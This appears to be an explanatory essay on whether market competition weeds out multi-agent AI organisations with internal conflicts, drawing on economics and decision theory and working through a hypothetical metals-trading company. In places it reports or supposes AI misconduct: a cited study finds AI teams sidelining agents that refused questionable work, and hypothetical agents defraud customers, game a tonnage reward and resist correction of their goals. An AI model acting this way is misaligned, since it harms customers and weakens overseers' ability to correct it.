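# Does Market Competition Eliminate AI Organisations with Internal Misalignment?

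## The argument and the kinds of misalignment it concerns

Market selection is the change in a population of organisations that occurs because some grow while others shrink or close. Economists have used the idea since the 1930s to explain why firms in an industry may end up with sensible business practices, whatever their managers intended. Applied to artificial intelligence, the idea implies that a group of AI agents whose members work at cross purposes will lose resources to better-governed rivals until it disappears, leaving only united groups. If that is right, competition contributes to alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) without anyone planning it. Whether it is right depends on the kind of disunity and on a chain of causes that can fail at several points.

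*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organisation as a group of language-model agents that take on different roles, communicate with one another and work together towards a common goal. This definition excludes systems whose agents compete with each other. The "common goal" has to mean the goal that the builders gave the group. Otherwise, a group with a member that quietly pursued something else would not count as an AI organisation, and no AI organisation could be internally misaligned. The economic argument also requires the group to have a stock of shared resources, because without them it has nothing to lose.

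### Four conditions in one company

Suppose three AI agents run a company that trades in industrial metals. A purchasing agent buys stock, a sales agent finds customers, and a treasury agent pays the bills and keeps the books. They share one bank account, which holds $1,000,000. The company needs $600,000 to keep trading. The other $400,000 is slack, meaning resources beyond what an organisation needs to survive, which let it carry losses for a while.

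At least four different things can go wrong in this company, and the word "misaligned" fits all of them.

Its collective choices may contradict one another. Suppose all three agents want the company to make money, and each has a consistent ranking of the metals it might hold, but the rankings differ because the agents' forecasts differ. If they decide by majority vote, copper can beat tin by two votes to one, tin can beat zinc by two to one, and zinc can beat copper by two to one. This contradiction comes from the voting rule. It is an instance of incoherent governance, meaning decision rules under which an organisation's choices, taken together, contradict one another.

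Members may also have aims of their own. Suppose the purchasing agent alone decides what to buy, so that there is no vote and no cycle, and its developers rewarded it for the tonnage it bought. It fills the warehouse with metal that nobody has ordered, and the company's account shrinks. Yet the company's purchases now follow one steady ranking (more metal is better than less), so an observer who looked only for contradictions would find none.

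Agents with the same aim can still waste money by failing to coordinate. For example, a customer might order 50 tonnes of copper. The sales agent buys the metal itself to save time, and the purchasing agent, which has not seen the message about that purchase, buys another 50 tonnes for the same order. Each assumed that no other agent had bought the copper. Such gaps are easy to build in. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues set up, coding agents could communicate with one another only through requests for approval.

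Outward misalignment occurs when the organisation as a whole acts against the interests or instructions of the people it should serve. For example, the three agents might agree to sell low-grade copper as high-grade, divide the work sensibly and carry it out smoothly. This harms the company's customers even though nothing is wrong inside the company.

The difference between outward misalignment and the internal kinds matters because one can increase as the other decreases. Across 12 business tasks, Shen and colleagues found that AI organisations scored higher on business goals, on average, than the same model working alone, but lower on adherence to its developer's published behaviour rules. When some agents in a consulting team refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and passed their contributions among themselves. The agents in conflict with their organisation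 were the ones that declined the questionable work. A process that removed this sort of internal conflict would have made the team more united without improving its conduct.

The argument from market selection concerns contradictory choices, private aims and failures of coordination, all of which make an organisation worse at achieving its own goal. Outward misalignment does not necessarily have this effect, and how competition affects it is a separate question.

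### The five steps

Written out as a chain of causes, the argument runs as follows.

1. Internal misalignment makes an organisation lose resources directly, or makes it accept deals that an outsider can exploit.
2. Rivals gain from this, either because they collect the loss themselves or because they win business that the divided organisation can no longer serve as cheaply.
3. The losses outrun the organisation's slack.
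4. The organisation shrinks, or it exits, which covers closure, bankruptcy and absorption by another organisation.
5. Better-governed organisations take its place and pass on their governance to the organisations that copy them or descend from them.

Each step of the argument needs conditions that the previous step does not supply. If double purchases and unsold stock cost the metals company $20,000 a month and it otherwise breaks even, its slack lasts 20 months and then it is in trouble. If instead its ordinary trading earns $30,000 a month before the waste, its account grows by $10,000 a month, and it can carry on indefinitely even though its agents interfere with one another. The account of a rival of the same size without the waste grows by $30,000 a month. After five years the divided company has $1.6 million and the rival $2.8 million, so the divided company's share of their combined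 funds has fallen from a half to about 36 per cent, but it is nowhere near exit. This counts as selection if the question is about market share but not if it is about survival, and writers who use the argument tend to switch between the two questions.

Without the fifth step, competition would eliminate one generation of badly governed organisations, but the next would have the same faults.

### Where the steps come from

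No single text states the whole argument. Its first two steps come from decision theory, the step from decision theory to AI comes from a 2008 paper, and the later steps come from a dispute among economists about how firms behave.

The economists' dispute began when researchers at Oxford in the late 1930s found many firms setting prices by a "full cost" rule, with no sign of the calculations that textbook theory attributed to them (Fonseca, *The Maximization Debates*). Roy Harrod replied in 1939 that something like natural selection might be at work, in which a procedure could start by accident and stay in use because it led to better results than the alternatives.

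Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) explains which firms survive without referring to their intentions. He argued that "maximise profits" cannot guide action under uncertainty, because every choice has a spread of possible outcomes and the spreads overlap. In his account, firms that realise positive profits survive, whatever their reasoning, and those that make losses disappear. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned anything. Edith Penrose objected that competition presupposes people who seek profits. Alchian answered, in Fonseca's summary, that she had confused intended profits with realised ones, and that only realised profits determine which firms survive.

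This is the source of the third and fourth steps, and it includes a warning that survival can be due to luck. Alchian borrowed a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If their heirs continue the game, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. A firm may therefore have lasted a long time only because many firms started out with it. By the same reasoning, an AI organisation's survival is only weak evidence that it is well governed until one knows how many others began and what risks they ran.

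Alchian also supplied a version of the fifth step, in which imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, and some of their copying errors turn out to be improvements. This inheritance is looser than biological inheritance because a firm can copy the wrong feature of a successful rival, and internal governance is not the most visible feature.

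The best-known version of the idea is Milton Friedman's. He argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximising their returns, because those that do not will seldom last. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximisation, and they spell out the mechanism that the early writers had left implicit. If a firm pays for its operations out of retained earnings, continued losses will exhaust them. If it depends on investors, they will refuse it new capital and may withdraw what they have already put in. The metals company could therefore run down its own account, or its owner could see the losses and move the money elsewhere, possibly long before the slack is gone. Blume and Easley report that later models support the selection argument for some economies and contradict it for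 others.

Israel Kirzner objected to the whole approach in 1962. According to Fonseca, he pointed out that the argument treats prices as given, although prices result from what all the firms do, including the badly run ones. Firms with the wrong routines might help to set prices at which they can keep making profits.

Readers came to credit Alchian with Friedman's stronger claim, that natural selection produces profit-maximising firms, and to call it "the Alchian thesis". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, showed that Alchian had considered and rejected this claim, and traced the mistake to readers accepting Friedman's interpretation at face value. Alchian's text supports Kay. Alchian wrote that positive profits are a weaker requirement than maximum profits, and that an economist may be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on what perfect foresight would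 have chosen. He came closest to Friedman's claim when he remarked that survival conditions may push the surviving firms towards an optimum that nobody can know. Fonseca describes Alchian's industries as moving towards the optimal decision but omits Alchian's doubt about expecting firms to converge on it.

The correction matters for AI organisations because Friedman's and Alchian's views lead to different forecasts. On Friedman's view, competition should leave only organisations that act as though they were fully coherent, whereas Alchian held that it favours those that do better than their actual competitors. He compared it to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If every metals company loses $20,000 a month because its agents duplicate each other's work, the loss puts none of them behind the others, and the duplication can last. Selection also cannot favour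 a form of governance that nobody has tried. In 1951 Stephen Enke tried to reconcile the two views by arguing that where firms are in active competition, only those at or near the optimum will earn enough to stay in business. Friedman's forecast would then depend on how intense the competition is, which is an empirical question and may have a different answer in each industry.

The first two steps come from decision theorists, who had long argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can be exploited. They had two standard ways of showing this. A money pump exploits circular preferences through a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the trader with less than it started with. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs through a set of bets, each acceptable to whoever takes it, that together lose money whatever happens. A group can hold inconsistent beliefs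 even when each member's own beliefs are consistent. For example, if the purchasing agent is confident that the price of copper will rise, the treasury agent is confident that it will fall, and both may bet from the same account, an outsider can take the other side of both bets.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that self-improving systems of any design would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which are numerical scores for how desirable each outcome is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his talk on the paper, gives the simplest example. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, using up time and energy without ever reaching a position it prefers overall. The agent loses even when no one exploits it, and other agents make the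 loss worse because they have an incentive to look for such weaknesses and take money from whoever has them. Omohundro concluded that both economic competition and biological evolution push agents towards rationality. He added that conflict between parts that are each rational often makes the whole irrational, as with the three voting agents.

Omohundro counts a system as exploited when it gives up resources and gets back nothing that it values. A company that cheats its customers with perfect consistency is not exploitable in this sense, so the argument gives no reason to expect competition to remove it.

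An agent can be open to exploitation without changing as a result. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's paper, accepts that an agent which does not maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average of those scores) will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances. It argues that this does not directly imply the agent will be driven to become a maximiser, and that real agents can only be approximately rational in any case. The losses also depend on somebody offering the agent ruinous trades.

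Omohundro partly anticipated this, saying in the talk that competition can only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. He therefore relied more on systems repairing themselves than on competition removing them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes irrationalities as opportunities for self-improvement, which a system will seek out and correct as it acquires more resources. Repair can produce the same population of coherent organisations as market selection without any organisation going out of business, so finding such a population would not show that selection had produced it. Repair may also be harder for a group than for a single system. Omohundro argues in the same essay that systems usually work hard to protect their existing goals from change. If he is right, a purchasing agent that its developers rewarded for tonnage has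 a reason to resist the correction that would save its company money.

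## How an outsider can profit from a divided group

An outsider could profit from either the metals company's circular votes or the conflicting bets its agents place from one account.

### A majority that votes in a circle

Suppose the three agents make these forecasts of what a standard lot of each metal will fetch.

| | Copper | Tin | Zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | $106,000 | $103,000 | $100,000 |
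| Sales agent | $100,000 | $106,000 | $103,000 |
| Treasury agent | $103,000 | $100,000 | $106,000 |

The company holds one lot of copper. An outsider offers one lot of zinc for the copper and a $1,000 fee. The sales and treasury agents each expect zinc to fetch $3,000 more than copper, so they outvote the purchasing agent. The outsider then offers one lot of tin for the zinc and another $1,000, and the purchasing and sales agents vote in favour. Finally, the outsider offers the copper back for the tin and another $1,000, and the purchasing and treasury agents accept. The company now has its copper again but has lost $3,000. The outsider has recovered the zinc and the tin and can repeat the three trades. After 133 such rounds, the company has lost $399,000 of its $400,000 slack.

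Each agent votes for the two swaps it expects to be profitable and against the one it expects to lose money. The group loses money because it votes on the swaps one at a time. The agents would all reject the three swaps as a package because, whatever their forecasts, copper less $3,000 is worse than copper.

Agents that can foresee the outsider's offers will lose less. Suppose they know that the outsider will make these three offers in this order and will leave after a refusal. The sales and treasury agents can then see that swapping zinc for tin leads back to copper, which both value below zinc. They vote against the tin, and the company keeps the zinc, having paid one fee for a metal that two of its three agents wanted. They would not have this warning if the outsider made one offer a week and never announced the next.

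### Two beliefs and one account

The company can also lose money without holding a vote. Suppose the purchasing and treasury agents can each sign small contracts without approval. The purchasing agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the price of copper will rise this month, while the treasury agent thinks the chance is 40 per cent. An outsider charges the purchasing agent $65 for a ticket that pays $100 if copper rises, which that agent values at $70. The outsider then buys an identical ticket from the treasury agent for $45, which is more than the $40 that agent thinks it is worth. The two payouts cancel, so the company loses $20 whether or not copper rises.

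| | Copper rises | Copper does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought for $65 | +$35 | −$65 |
| Ticket sold for $45 | −$55 | +$45 |
| Company's account | −$20 | −$20 |

The gap between the two estimates is worth $30 on a $100 ticket. Here the outsider takes $20 of it, and each agent believes it has earned the company $5. An outsider who offered prices closer to $70 and $40 could take almost all of the $30.

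Telling the agents about each other's trades does not alone solve the problem. The purchasing agent would conclude that its colleague had lost $25 by selling a $70 ticket for $45. The treasury agent would conclude that the purchasing agent had lost $25 by paying $65 for a $40 ticket. They would agree that the two trades together cost the company $20, and each would blame the other. But each would still expect its own trade to add $5, whatever the other did, so it would have a reason to repeat it. The trades stop only if someone can block them or if both agents agree not to make them.

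### Must a group share its odds?

Pettigrew's essay *Should we agree?* (2022) gives the general result behind this example. It assumes that an agent whose probability for an event is p will pay any price below p × S for a ticket that pays S if the event happens. If no single probability distribution fits the beliefs of all the members, an outsider can offer them bets that each will accept but that together are certain to lose the group money. If one distribution fits them all, no such set of bets exists. Pettigrew credits the simplest case, in which two members disagree about the same event, to Ryder (1981) and Gillies (1991).

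Members can fail this test without disagreeing about any one event. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, describe a man who gives NASA's Perseverance rover a 40 per cent chance of launching and a 60 per cent chance of landing safely. He will sell a $100 ticket on the launch for $45 and buy a $100 ticket on the landing for $55. These trades leave him $10 down, and he can collect $100 on the landing only if he has to pay out $100 on the launch, so he loses at least $10 whatever happens. If his job is divided between two agents, one that handles launches and believes 40 per cent and another that handles landings and believes 60 per cent, each agent is consistent and they have no question in common, but their joint account is open to the same loss.

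The philosopher Donald Gillies concluded that a group with a common interest should agree on its betting quotients. A betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by the prize, so the $65 ticket has a quotient of 0.65. If the members trade bets on an event only at one agreed quotient, an outsider has no difference in their prices to exploit. Gillies called this quotient the group's intersubjective probability.

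The members can agree on odds without sharing a belief. Rowbottom's *Group level interpretations of probability* defines a group's degrees of belief as the quotients its members have agreed on, whatever each of them privately thinks. Zappia (2021), in *A Comment on Donald Gillies's «Difficulties in the Logical Interpretation of Probability»*, points out that investors who distrust the consensus still need probabilities of their own. The purchasing agent could therefore still believe 70 per cent, as long as it traded the company's money at the agreed figure.

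David Christensen, also writing in 1991, thought that losses of this kind prove much less. In his example, which Easwaran and Stern quote, he gives rain a 25 per cent chance and his wife gives it 50 per cent. A bookmaker stakes $1 against Christensen's $3 that it will rain, then $2 against his wife's $2 that it will not, and makes $1 from the couple whether or not it rains. Christensen thought it absurd to conclude that a husband and wife must agree about the weather. Rowbottom replied that he consults his own wife before he invests their savings, and that a couple who share a bank account and can talk to each other would be foolish to keep losing money this way.

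Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, took a position between the two. He repaired Gillies's argument but held that it needs further assumptions to establish what a group ought to do, and that the resulting rules apply to fewer groups than Gillies had intended. Easwaran and Stern, who build on both writers, propose two conditions, that the members share the value at stake and that they can coordinate. Two politicians from one party who stake its popularity on opposite movements of the stock market meet both conditions and should align their odds. A wealthy donor who wants the party to win but is legally barred from coordinating with its candidates fails the second. The party may lose just as much, but Easwaran and Stern do not call anyone irrational for it. Pettigrew is more sceptical, accepting the theorem about bets but thinking the case for consensus built on it fails.

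Market selection depends on money, not on the blame that these restrictions concern. The donor's party loses support whether or not anyone has been unreasonable. Similarly, a company whose agents cannot talk to each other may be the easiest target for an outsider even if it is not irrational in Easwaran and Stern's sense. The theorem therefore matters more to the argument about competition than the dispute over what it obliges people to do.

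### The puzzle of the hats

The agents in the ticket example disagree, so a critic could say that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. In *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009), Bovens and Rabinowicz asked whether a group could be open to a sure loss even if its members began with identical beliefs and reasoned perfectly. They returned to the question in *Bets on Hats* (2011), which is less technical and makes some corrections.

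Three players put on hats in the dark. A fair coin toss has decided whether each hat is black or white. The players share one pot of money and want only to increase it, but any player may bet from it on her own. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own.

The bet is that the hats are not all the same colour. In the dark, everyone gives this a probability of 3/4, since it holds for six of the eight possible combinations. A bookmaker sells the group a ticket for $3, the fair price, that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. Once the lights are on, at least one player must see two hats of the same colour. Whether the ticket pays then depends only on her own hat, so her probability falls to 1/2 and she now considers $2 a fair price. The bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $2. If anyone sells, the bookmaker makes $1 whatever the colours are,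 without knowing more than the players do.

Bovens and Rabinowicz originally meant this as a paradox, but they came to think the sale at $2 would not happen. Suppose Alice sees two hats of the same colour and expects any other player who sees the same to offer to sell, but the bookmaker will buy only one ticket. The table shows what the sale would add to the group's pot.

| | Alice offers to sell | Alice holds back |
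|---|---|---|
| Hats differ (probability 1/2) | −$2 | $0 |
| Hats all alike (probability 1/2) | +$2 | +$2 |
| Expected result | $0 | +$1 |

If the hats differ, the other two players can see this and will stay silent, so only Alice's offer can cause the loss. If the hats are all alike, the others also see two matching hats, and one of them will make the sale without her. Alice therefore does better by not offering. All three players can reason this way, so a plan in which everyone offers to sell on seeing two matching hats is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy.

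The plan also looks bad from the start of the game. At least one player always sees two matching hats, so a group that sells whenever this happens will sell every time. Before seeing any hats, all three players would have refused to sell a ticket worth $3 for $2.

In 2009 Bovens and Rabinowicz concluded that the rational course is not to sell, because nobody offers to sell in the only equilibrium where all the players act alike. In 2011 they reached a weaker conclusion, having found other equilibria. In one of these, a single designated player offers to sell if she sees matching hats. A sale is therefore possible, but the bookmaker cannot count on it and so has no guaranteed profit.

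The bookmaker gains less from making a better offer than one might expect. The 2009 paper considers a bookmaker who reduces the prize that the seller may have to pay. Players then sometimes offer to sell, and do so more often if each cares only about her own winnings. By the paper's formulas, if the bookmaker gave up as much as 90 cents of the $1 profit, a player who sees matching hats would offer to sell about 26 per cent of the time when playing for the group and about 55 per cent of the time when playing for herself.

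Schwarz agrees that the players should refuse but disputes the reason. Bovens and Rabinowicz take the case to show that the odds at which a rational person offers to bet can differ from her degree of belief. In *The puzzle of the hats*, Schwarz objects that they have misdescribed the bet, because the bookmaker is offering Alice a sale at $2 that goes through only if he picks her. He is certain to pick her if the hats differ but has only a one-in-three chance of picking her if they are all alike. The offer is therefore worth ½ × (−$2) + ½ × ⅓ × $2, or about −67 cents, so Alice can refuse it without conflict between her odds and her beliefs. A reader commenting under the essay compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize.

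The 2009 paper reaches the same figure of −67 cents for players who care about their own winnings. For players with a shared pot, Schwarz's calculation omits Alice's benefit when the bookmaker picks someone else and the hats are all the same colour. That benefit is why the table values holding back at a full dollar to the group. By 2011 Bovens and Rabinowicz also explained the case by the link between the colours and Alice's chance of making the sale, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe the bet.

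The puzzle suggests that a group of AI agents with different information need not be exploitable if each agent asks why it has received an offer. An agent that only compares the price with its own probability would sell, giving the bookmaker its profit. Asking why the offer arrived does not protect the metals company in the ticket example. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that this reasoning applies only where several members might make the sale. Where only one member could be willing to sell, as with Christensen's couple or the treasury agent, they regard the sure loss as "unassailable".

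### The no-arbitrage condition

An arbitrage is a combination of trades that makes money in every possible outcome. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that the absence of arbitrage is the core of economic rationality, and they give a test for it. The test uses a list of every small gamble that an agent will accept, with its payoff in each outcome. An opponent cannot make a sure profit from the agent if and only if some probability distribution over the outcomes gives every gamble on the list an expected value of zero or more for the agent.

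The same test works for a group with shared funds if the list includes every gamble that any member will accept on the group's behalf. Let π be the probability that copper rises. Buying a ticket for $65 has a non-negative expected value only if π is at least 0.65, and selling one for $45 does only if π is at most 0.45. No value of π satisfies both conditions, so the company is open to arbitrage.

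This also shows that Gillies's rule is stricter than it needs to be to keep a group safe. Nau and McCardle allow an agent to have a lower price for buying than for selling. For bets on a single event, the company is safe as long as no member will pay more for a ticket than another member will accept for it. If the purchasing agent were cautious enough to pay at most $50, and the treasury agent refused to sell for less than $55, the outsider would have no guaranteed profit, even if the agents' beliefs stayed at 70 and 40 per cent.

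Separate owners can reach a similar result by trading with each other. The probability that an agent's prices reveal is, in Nau and McCardle's account, a mixture of its belief and its need for money. They write it as

π(s) ∝ p(s) × u′(w(s)),

where p(s) is the agent's belief that outcome s will occur, w(s) is its wealth in that outcome, and u′ is the value it places on one more dollar at that level of wealth. In a complete market, where agents can trade claims on every outcome, trading ends only when these revealed probabilities are the same for everyone.

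Suppose the purchasing and treasury agents were two separate firms with $100 each, and that doubling a firm's money halved the value it put on an extra dollar. They would trade until both valued a ticket that pays $100 if copper rises at $55. The optimistic firm would then have about $127 if copper rose and $67 if it did not, and the pessimistic firm about $73 and $133. They would still disagree about copper, but an outsider could no longer profit by buying from one and selling to the other. Two agents that share an account cannot reach a common price this way, because a bet between them takes money out of the company's account and puts it straight back, which changes neither agent's position.

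### What every case requires

The outsider's profit is a sure loss for someone only if the buyer and seller share the same funds. If the two copper tickets belonged to separate firms, the outsider would still collect $20 as the go-between, but each firm would have made an ordinary gamble that it could win. The buyer would gain $35 if copper rose and lose $65 otherwise, while the seller would lose $55 if copper rose and gain $45 otherwise.

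An outsider's sure profit also requires either that more than one member can commit the group's money or that the winning majority changes from one decision to the next. If only the treasury agent could trade tickets, the company would never buy at $65 and sell at $45, however strongly the purchasing agent disagreed. It might still lose money because the treasury agent's forecast was poor, but no outsider could be sure of profiting from that. In the metals cycle, no agent can trade alone, and the group loses money because different majorities approve different trades.

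The outsider's method requires the group to decide on each trade separately. Nau and McCardle assume this for small gambles and call it additivity, meaning that an agent that will accept each of two gambles will accept both together. A company violates this assumption if somebody compares the tickets before signing or puts the three swaps to a single vote, and some governance rules make such comparisons routine. In the hats case, the players have no common check on their bets, but each can partly make up for this by working out what the others will do.

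The outsider has to know where the group is divided. Bovens and Rabinowicz's bookmaker must know how the players' probabilities will differ, though he needs no special knowledge of the hats. An outsider who sells the $65 ticket and then finds that the treasury agent also believes 70 per cent is left with a gamble instead of a profit. Finding out may be easy, however. The metals company would refuse tin for its copper and accept zinc, and the outsider would learn from each answer how one more vote goes.

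Easwaran and Stern remark that couples seldom need to worry about a clever bookmaker exploiting their disagreements. In markets, however, Nau and McCardle consider it conventional wisdom that arbitrageurs put selective pressure on irrational traders, and they expect this pressure to be strongest where arbitrage is most active. An AI organisation that trades with the public all day is therefore more exposed than one that does a fixed job for a single client, although competition between outsiders may change who gets the money.

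## Governance rules that prevent exploitation

The metals company can stop the circular trades by changing how it approves trades, without settling any of its disagreements about prices.

The company could replace plain majority voting with one of three other rules. Under a veto rule, a trade goes ahead only if all three agents accept it. Under a ledger rule, the agents still vote by majority, but a central record lists every position the company has held. This rule blocks any trade certain to leave the company worse off than in one of those positions, for example with the same metal and less money. Under a single-trader rule, only the treasury agent can deal with outsiders. The table shows what happens if the company starts with copper and the outsider makes the same three offers, each for a $1,000 fee.

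| Rule | Zinc for copper | Tin for zinc | Copper for tin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Copper, $3,000 in fees, and the round can start again |
| Veto | Refuses | – | – | Copper, no fees |
| Ledger | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Tin, $2,000 in fees |
| Single trader | Accepts | Refuses | – | Zinc, $1,000 in fees |

Under the veto rule, a trade passes only if it improves the company's position according to every agent's forecast. Unless the forecasts change along the way, a series of approved trades therefore cannot leave the company with the same copper and less money, which every forecast would rate as worse. The single-trader rule is safe here because the treasury agent does the trading, ranks zinc first and will not pay to give it up. As the single trader, the purchasing agent would have kept the copper, and the sales agent would have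 stopped at tin.

The veto and the ledger each also prevent the loss on the two copper tickets. With vetoes, the treasury agent blocks the purchase at $65 and the purchasing agent blocks the sale at $45. The ledger allows the purchase but blocks the sale, because the two together would leave the company $20 poorer whether or not copper rises.

### What the rules cost

Vetoes block good trades as well as bad ones. Suppose an outsider offers to trade one lot of nickel for the company's copper plus a $1,000 fee, and the purchasing, sales and treasury agents expect the nickel to sell for $105,000, $110,000 and $112,000 respectively. The average of their forecasts implies that the company would gain $5,000 from the trade, but the purchasing agent expects a $2,000 loss and vetoes it. The problem gets worse as the group grows. If each member independently approves a good trade 90 per cent of the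 time, a group of three will approve it unanimously 73 per cent of the time, and a group of ten only 35 per cent. The company also has to wait for its slowest member, and any member can hold up a trade to extract a concession.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that a veto can even cost the company a guaranteed gain. Suppose the outsider offers zinc for the copper with no fee, and will then trade the copper back with $5,000 on top. All three agents would accept the second trade, but the purchasing agent vetoes the first. The company would get the money only if that agent knew about the second trade in advance.

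The ledger is more permissive, allowing both the nickel swap and the $5,000 gain, but the outsider collects two fees before it stops the third trade, and could have charged almost $3,000 for each. The ledger must also track trading losses separately from ordinary income. Otherwise, if the company earned $50,000 from sales while it held tin, the extra cash would offset the fees, and the outsider could make two more trades before the ledger stopped the next. Every agent also has to check the same record before it trades, which slows down a company whose agents trade simultaneously.

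A ledger can also block a sensible change of mind. If the company swaps copper for zinc and then learns that a large zinc mine is reopening, it may be right to pay $1,000 to switch back to copper, but the ledger forbids it. Thornley proposes a similar policy for single agents, of never choosing an option they rank below one they have already turned down. When a reader raised a version of this problem in the discussion under the essay, the reply limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. A metals company receives new information all day, so somebody would have to decide how much of it justifies a reversal.

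The single-trader rule is the quickest but concentrates the most power. The company's holdings follow one agent's forecast, and the other two agents' knowledge of metals affects them only if the trader listens. An outsider who deceives the trader has access to the whole account. The rule also doesn't protect against a trader with aims of its own, such as the purchasing agent that buys to increase tonnage.

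### Committees and gaps in preferences

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) provides a theory behind the veto rule. It begins with an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and won't trade it for the other kind. The agent has a gap in its preferences, meaning that it neither ranks one pizza above the other nor ranks them as equal. If it were indifferent between them, it would swap them freely.

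An indifferent agent will take whichever option comes with an extra dollar, but an agent with a gap may still refuse to switch. Under the veto rule, the metals company has such a gap between copper and zinc. It will not give up copper for zinc unless the outsider adds more than $6,000, because the purchasing agent would otherwise veto the trade. It also will not accept less than $3,000 to give up zinc for copper, because the other two would veto that.

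Wentworth shows that a committee whose members must all agree behaves like an agent with incomplete preferences. If one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever it has. It never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, so nobody can drain its money this way. Conversely, any set of preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, matches the behaviour of some committee of this kind in which each member ranks every option.

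The theory extends to systems whose choices depend on their history. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different states. A comment under the essay applies the same reasoning to a device that detects and stops cycles. A system with such a device never returns to its starting state, because the device's memory has changed. The company with a ledger therefore also fits Wentworth's description, even though its agents vote by majority.

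Wentworth wrote that we usually expect a system to be inexploitable because of some pressure, such as evolution or market competition, and that this pressure is usually the same whether or not the system's choices depend on its history. Competition could then produce committees as readily as single-minded agents, but the result depends on the committee's rule. The metals company also consists of agents with complete rankings, yet its choices cycle under majority voting. Wentworth's proof does not cover choices under uncertainty, and he called extending it to them a wide-open problem.

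### Contracts that close the gaps

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) accept that nobody can money-pump the committee but argue that its members are missing gains they could get by making contracts with one another. In their example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza and score the toppings as follows.

| | Lorell | Wentworth |
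|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They can make this possible with a contract in which each gives up his veto.

Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and then get one offer, which is equally likely to be any of the three toppings. With vetoes, they end up with mushroom a third of the time, pepperoni a sixth and anchovy half. The contract lowers mushroom to a sixth and raises pepperoni to a third, leaving anchovy unchanged, so each man's average score rises by a sixth of a point. If offers of pepperoni were three times as common as offers of anchovy, Lorell would concede more than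 he gained. They could correct this by drawing lots in advance to decide whether his concession applies.

The same kind of contract works whenever all the members prefer one option to another and the group does not rank a third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have a reason to keep making contracts until no such case remains, and that the group then acts like a single agent maximising one utility function. If the only choices were copper, tin and zinc, the metals company's agents would gain nothing from such a contract, because no swap appeals to all three agents. They might gain if outsiders also traded low-grade copper that every agent valued at $2,000 less than ordinary copper. All three agents would prefer ordinary copper to low-grade, and the group would not rank zinc against either.

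The argument makes several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. It assumes that the members ignore the future when they vote on a trade but think about it when they sign the contract. This is odd in a person but reasonable if a designer sets the rules in advance. It also assumes that the members can make any contract, keep to it, and agree on how to divide the gains. If an option's value changes with time or new information, the contract has to specify a policy, not just a fixed ranking.

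They also assume that the members expect the same offers. This is a serious difficulty for the metals company, because forecasting the price of zinc means forecasting future offers. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members with different expectations might use bets or insurance to reach a deal. Agents that share one account cannot use this remedy, because bets between them cancel out.

Even a contract that closes every gap leaves the members with different preferences. Lorell, for example, still likes anchovy best after he signs. The contract settles what the pair will do, and each member accepts it because he expects to do better on his own scores.

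Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains if they choose among whole plans instead of single trades. At each point, the agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and follows any that was not clearly worse than another of them when judged from an earlier point. Petersen adapted this rule from Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality does not require complete preferences.

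Petersen also argues that following the rule does not gradually close the gaps. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay. A comment on Petersen's essay objects that the rule still closes the gaps, but at the start, when the agent picks its plan. The dispute matters for predicting whether a group will come to act like one agent, but it matters less for the company's finances, since the company avoids a sure loss either way.

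### Is there a theorem?

Omohundro relied on what he called the expected utility theorem, according to which a system that does not maximise expected utility has weaknesses that make it lose resources for nothing. Thornley disputes this, arguing that no theorem proves that an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or be liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

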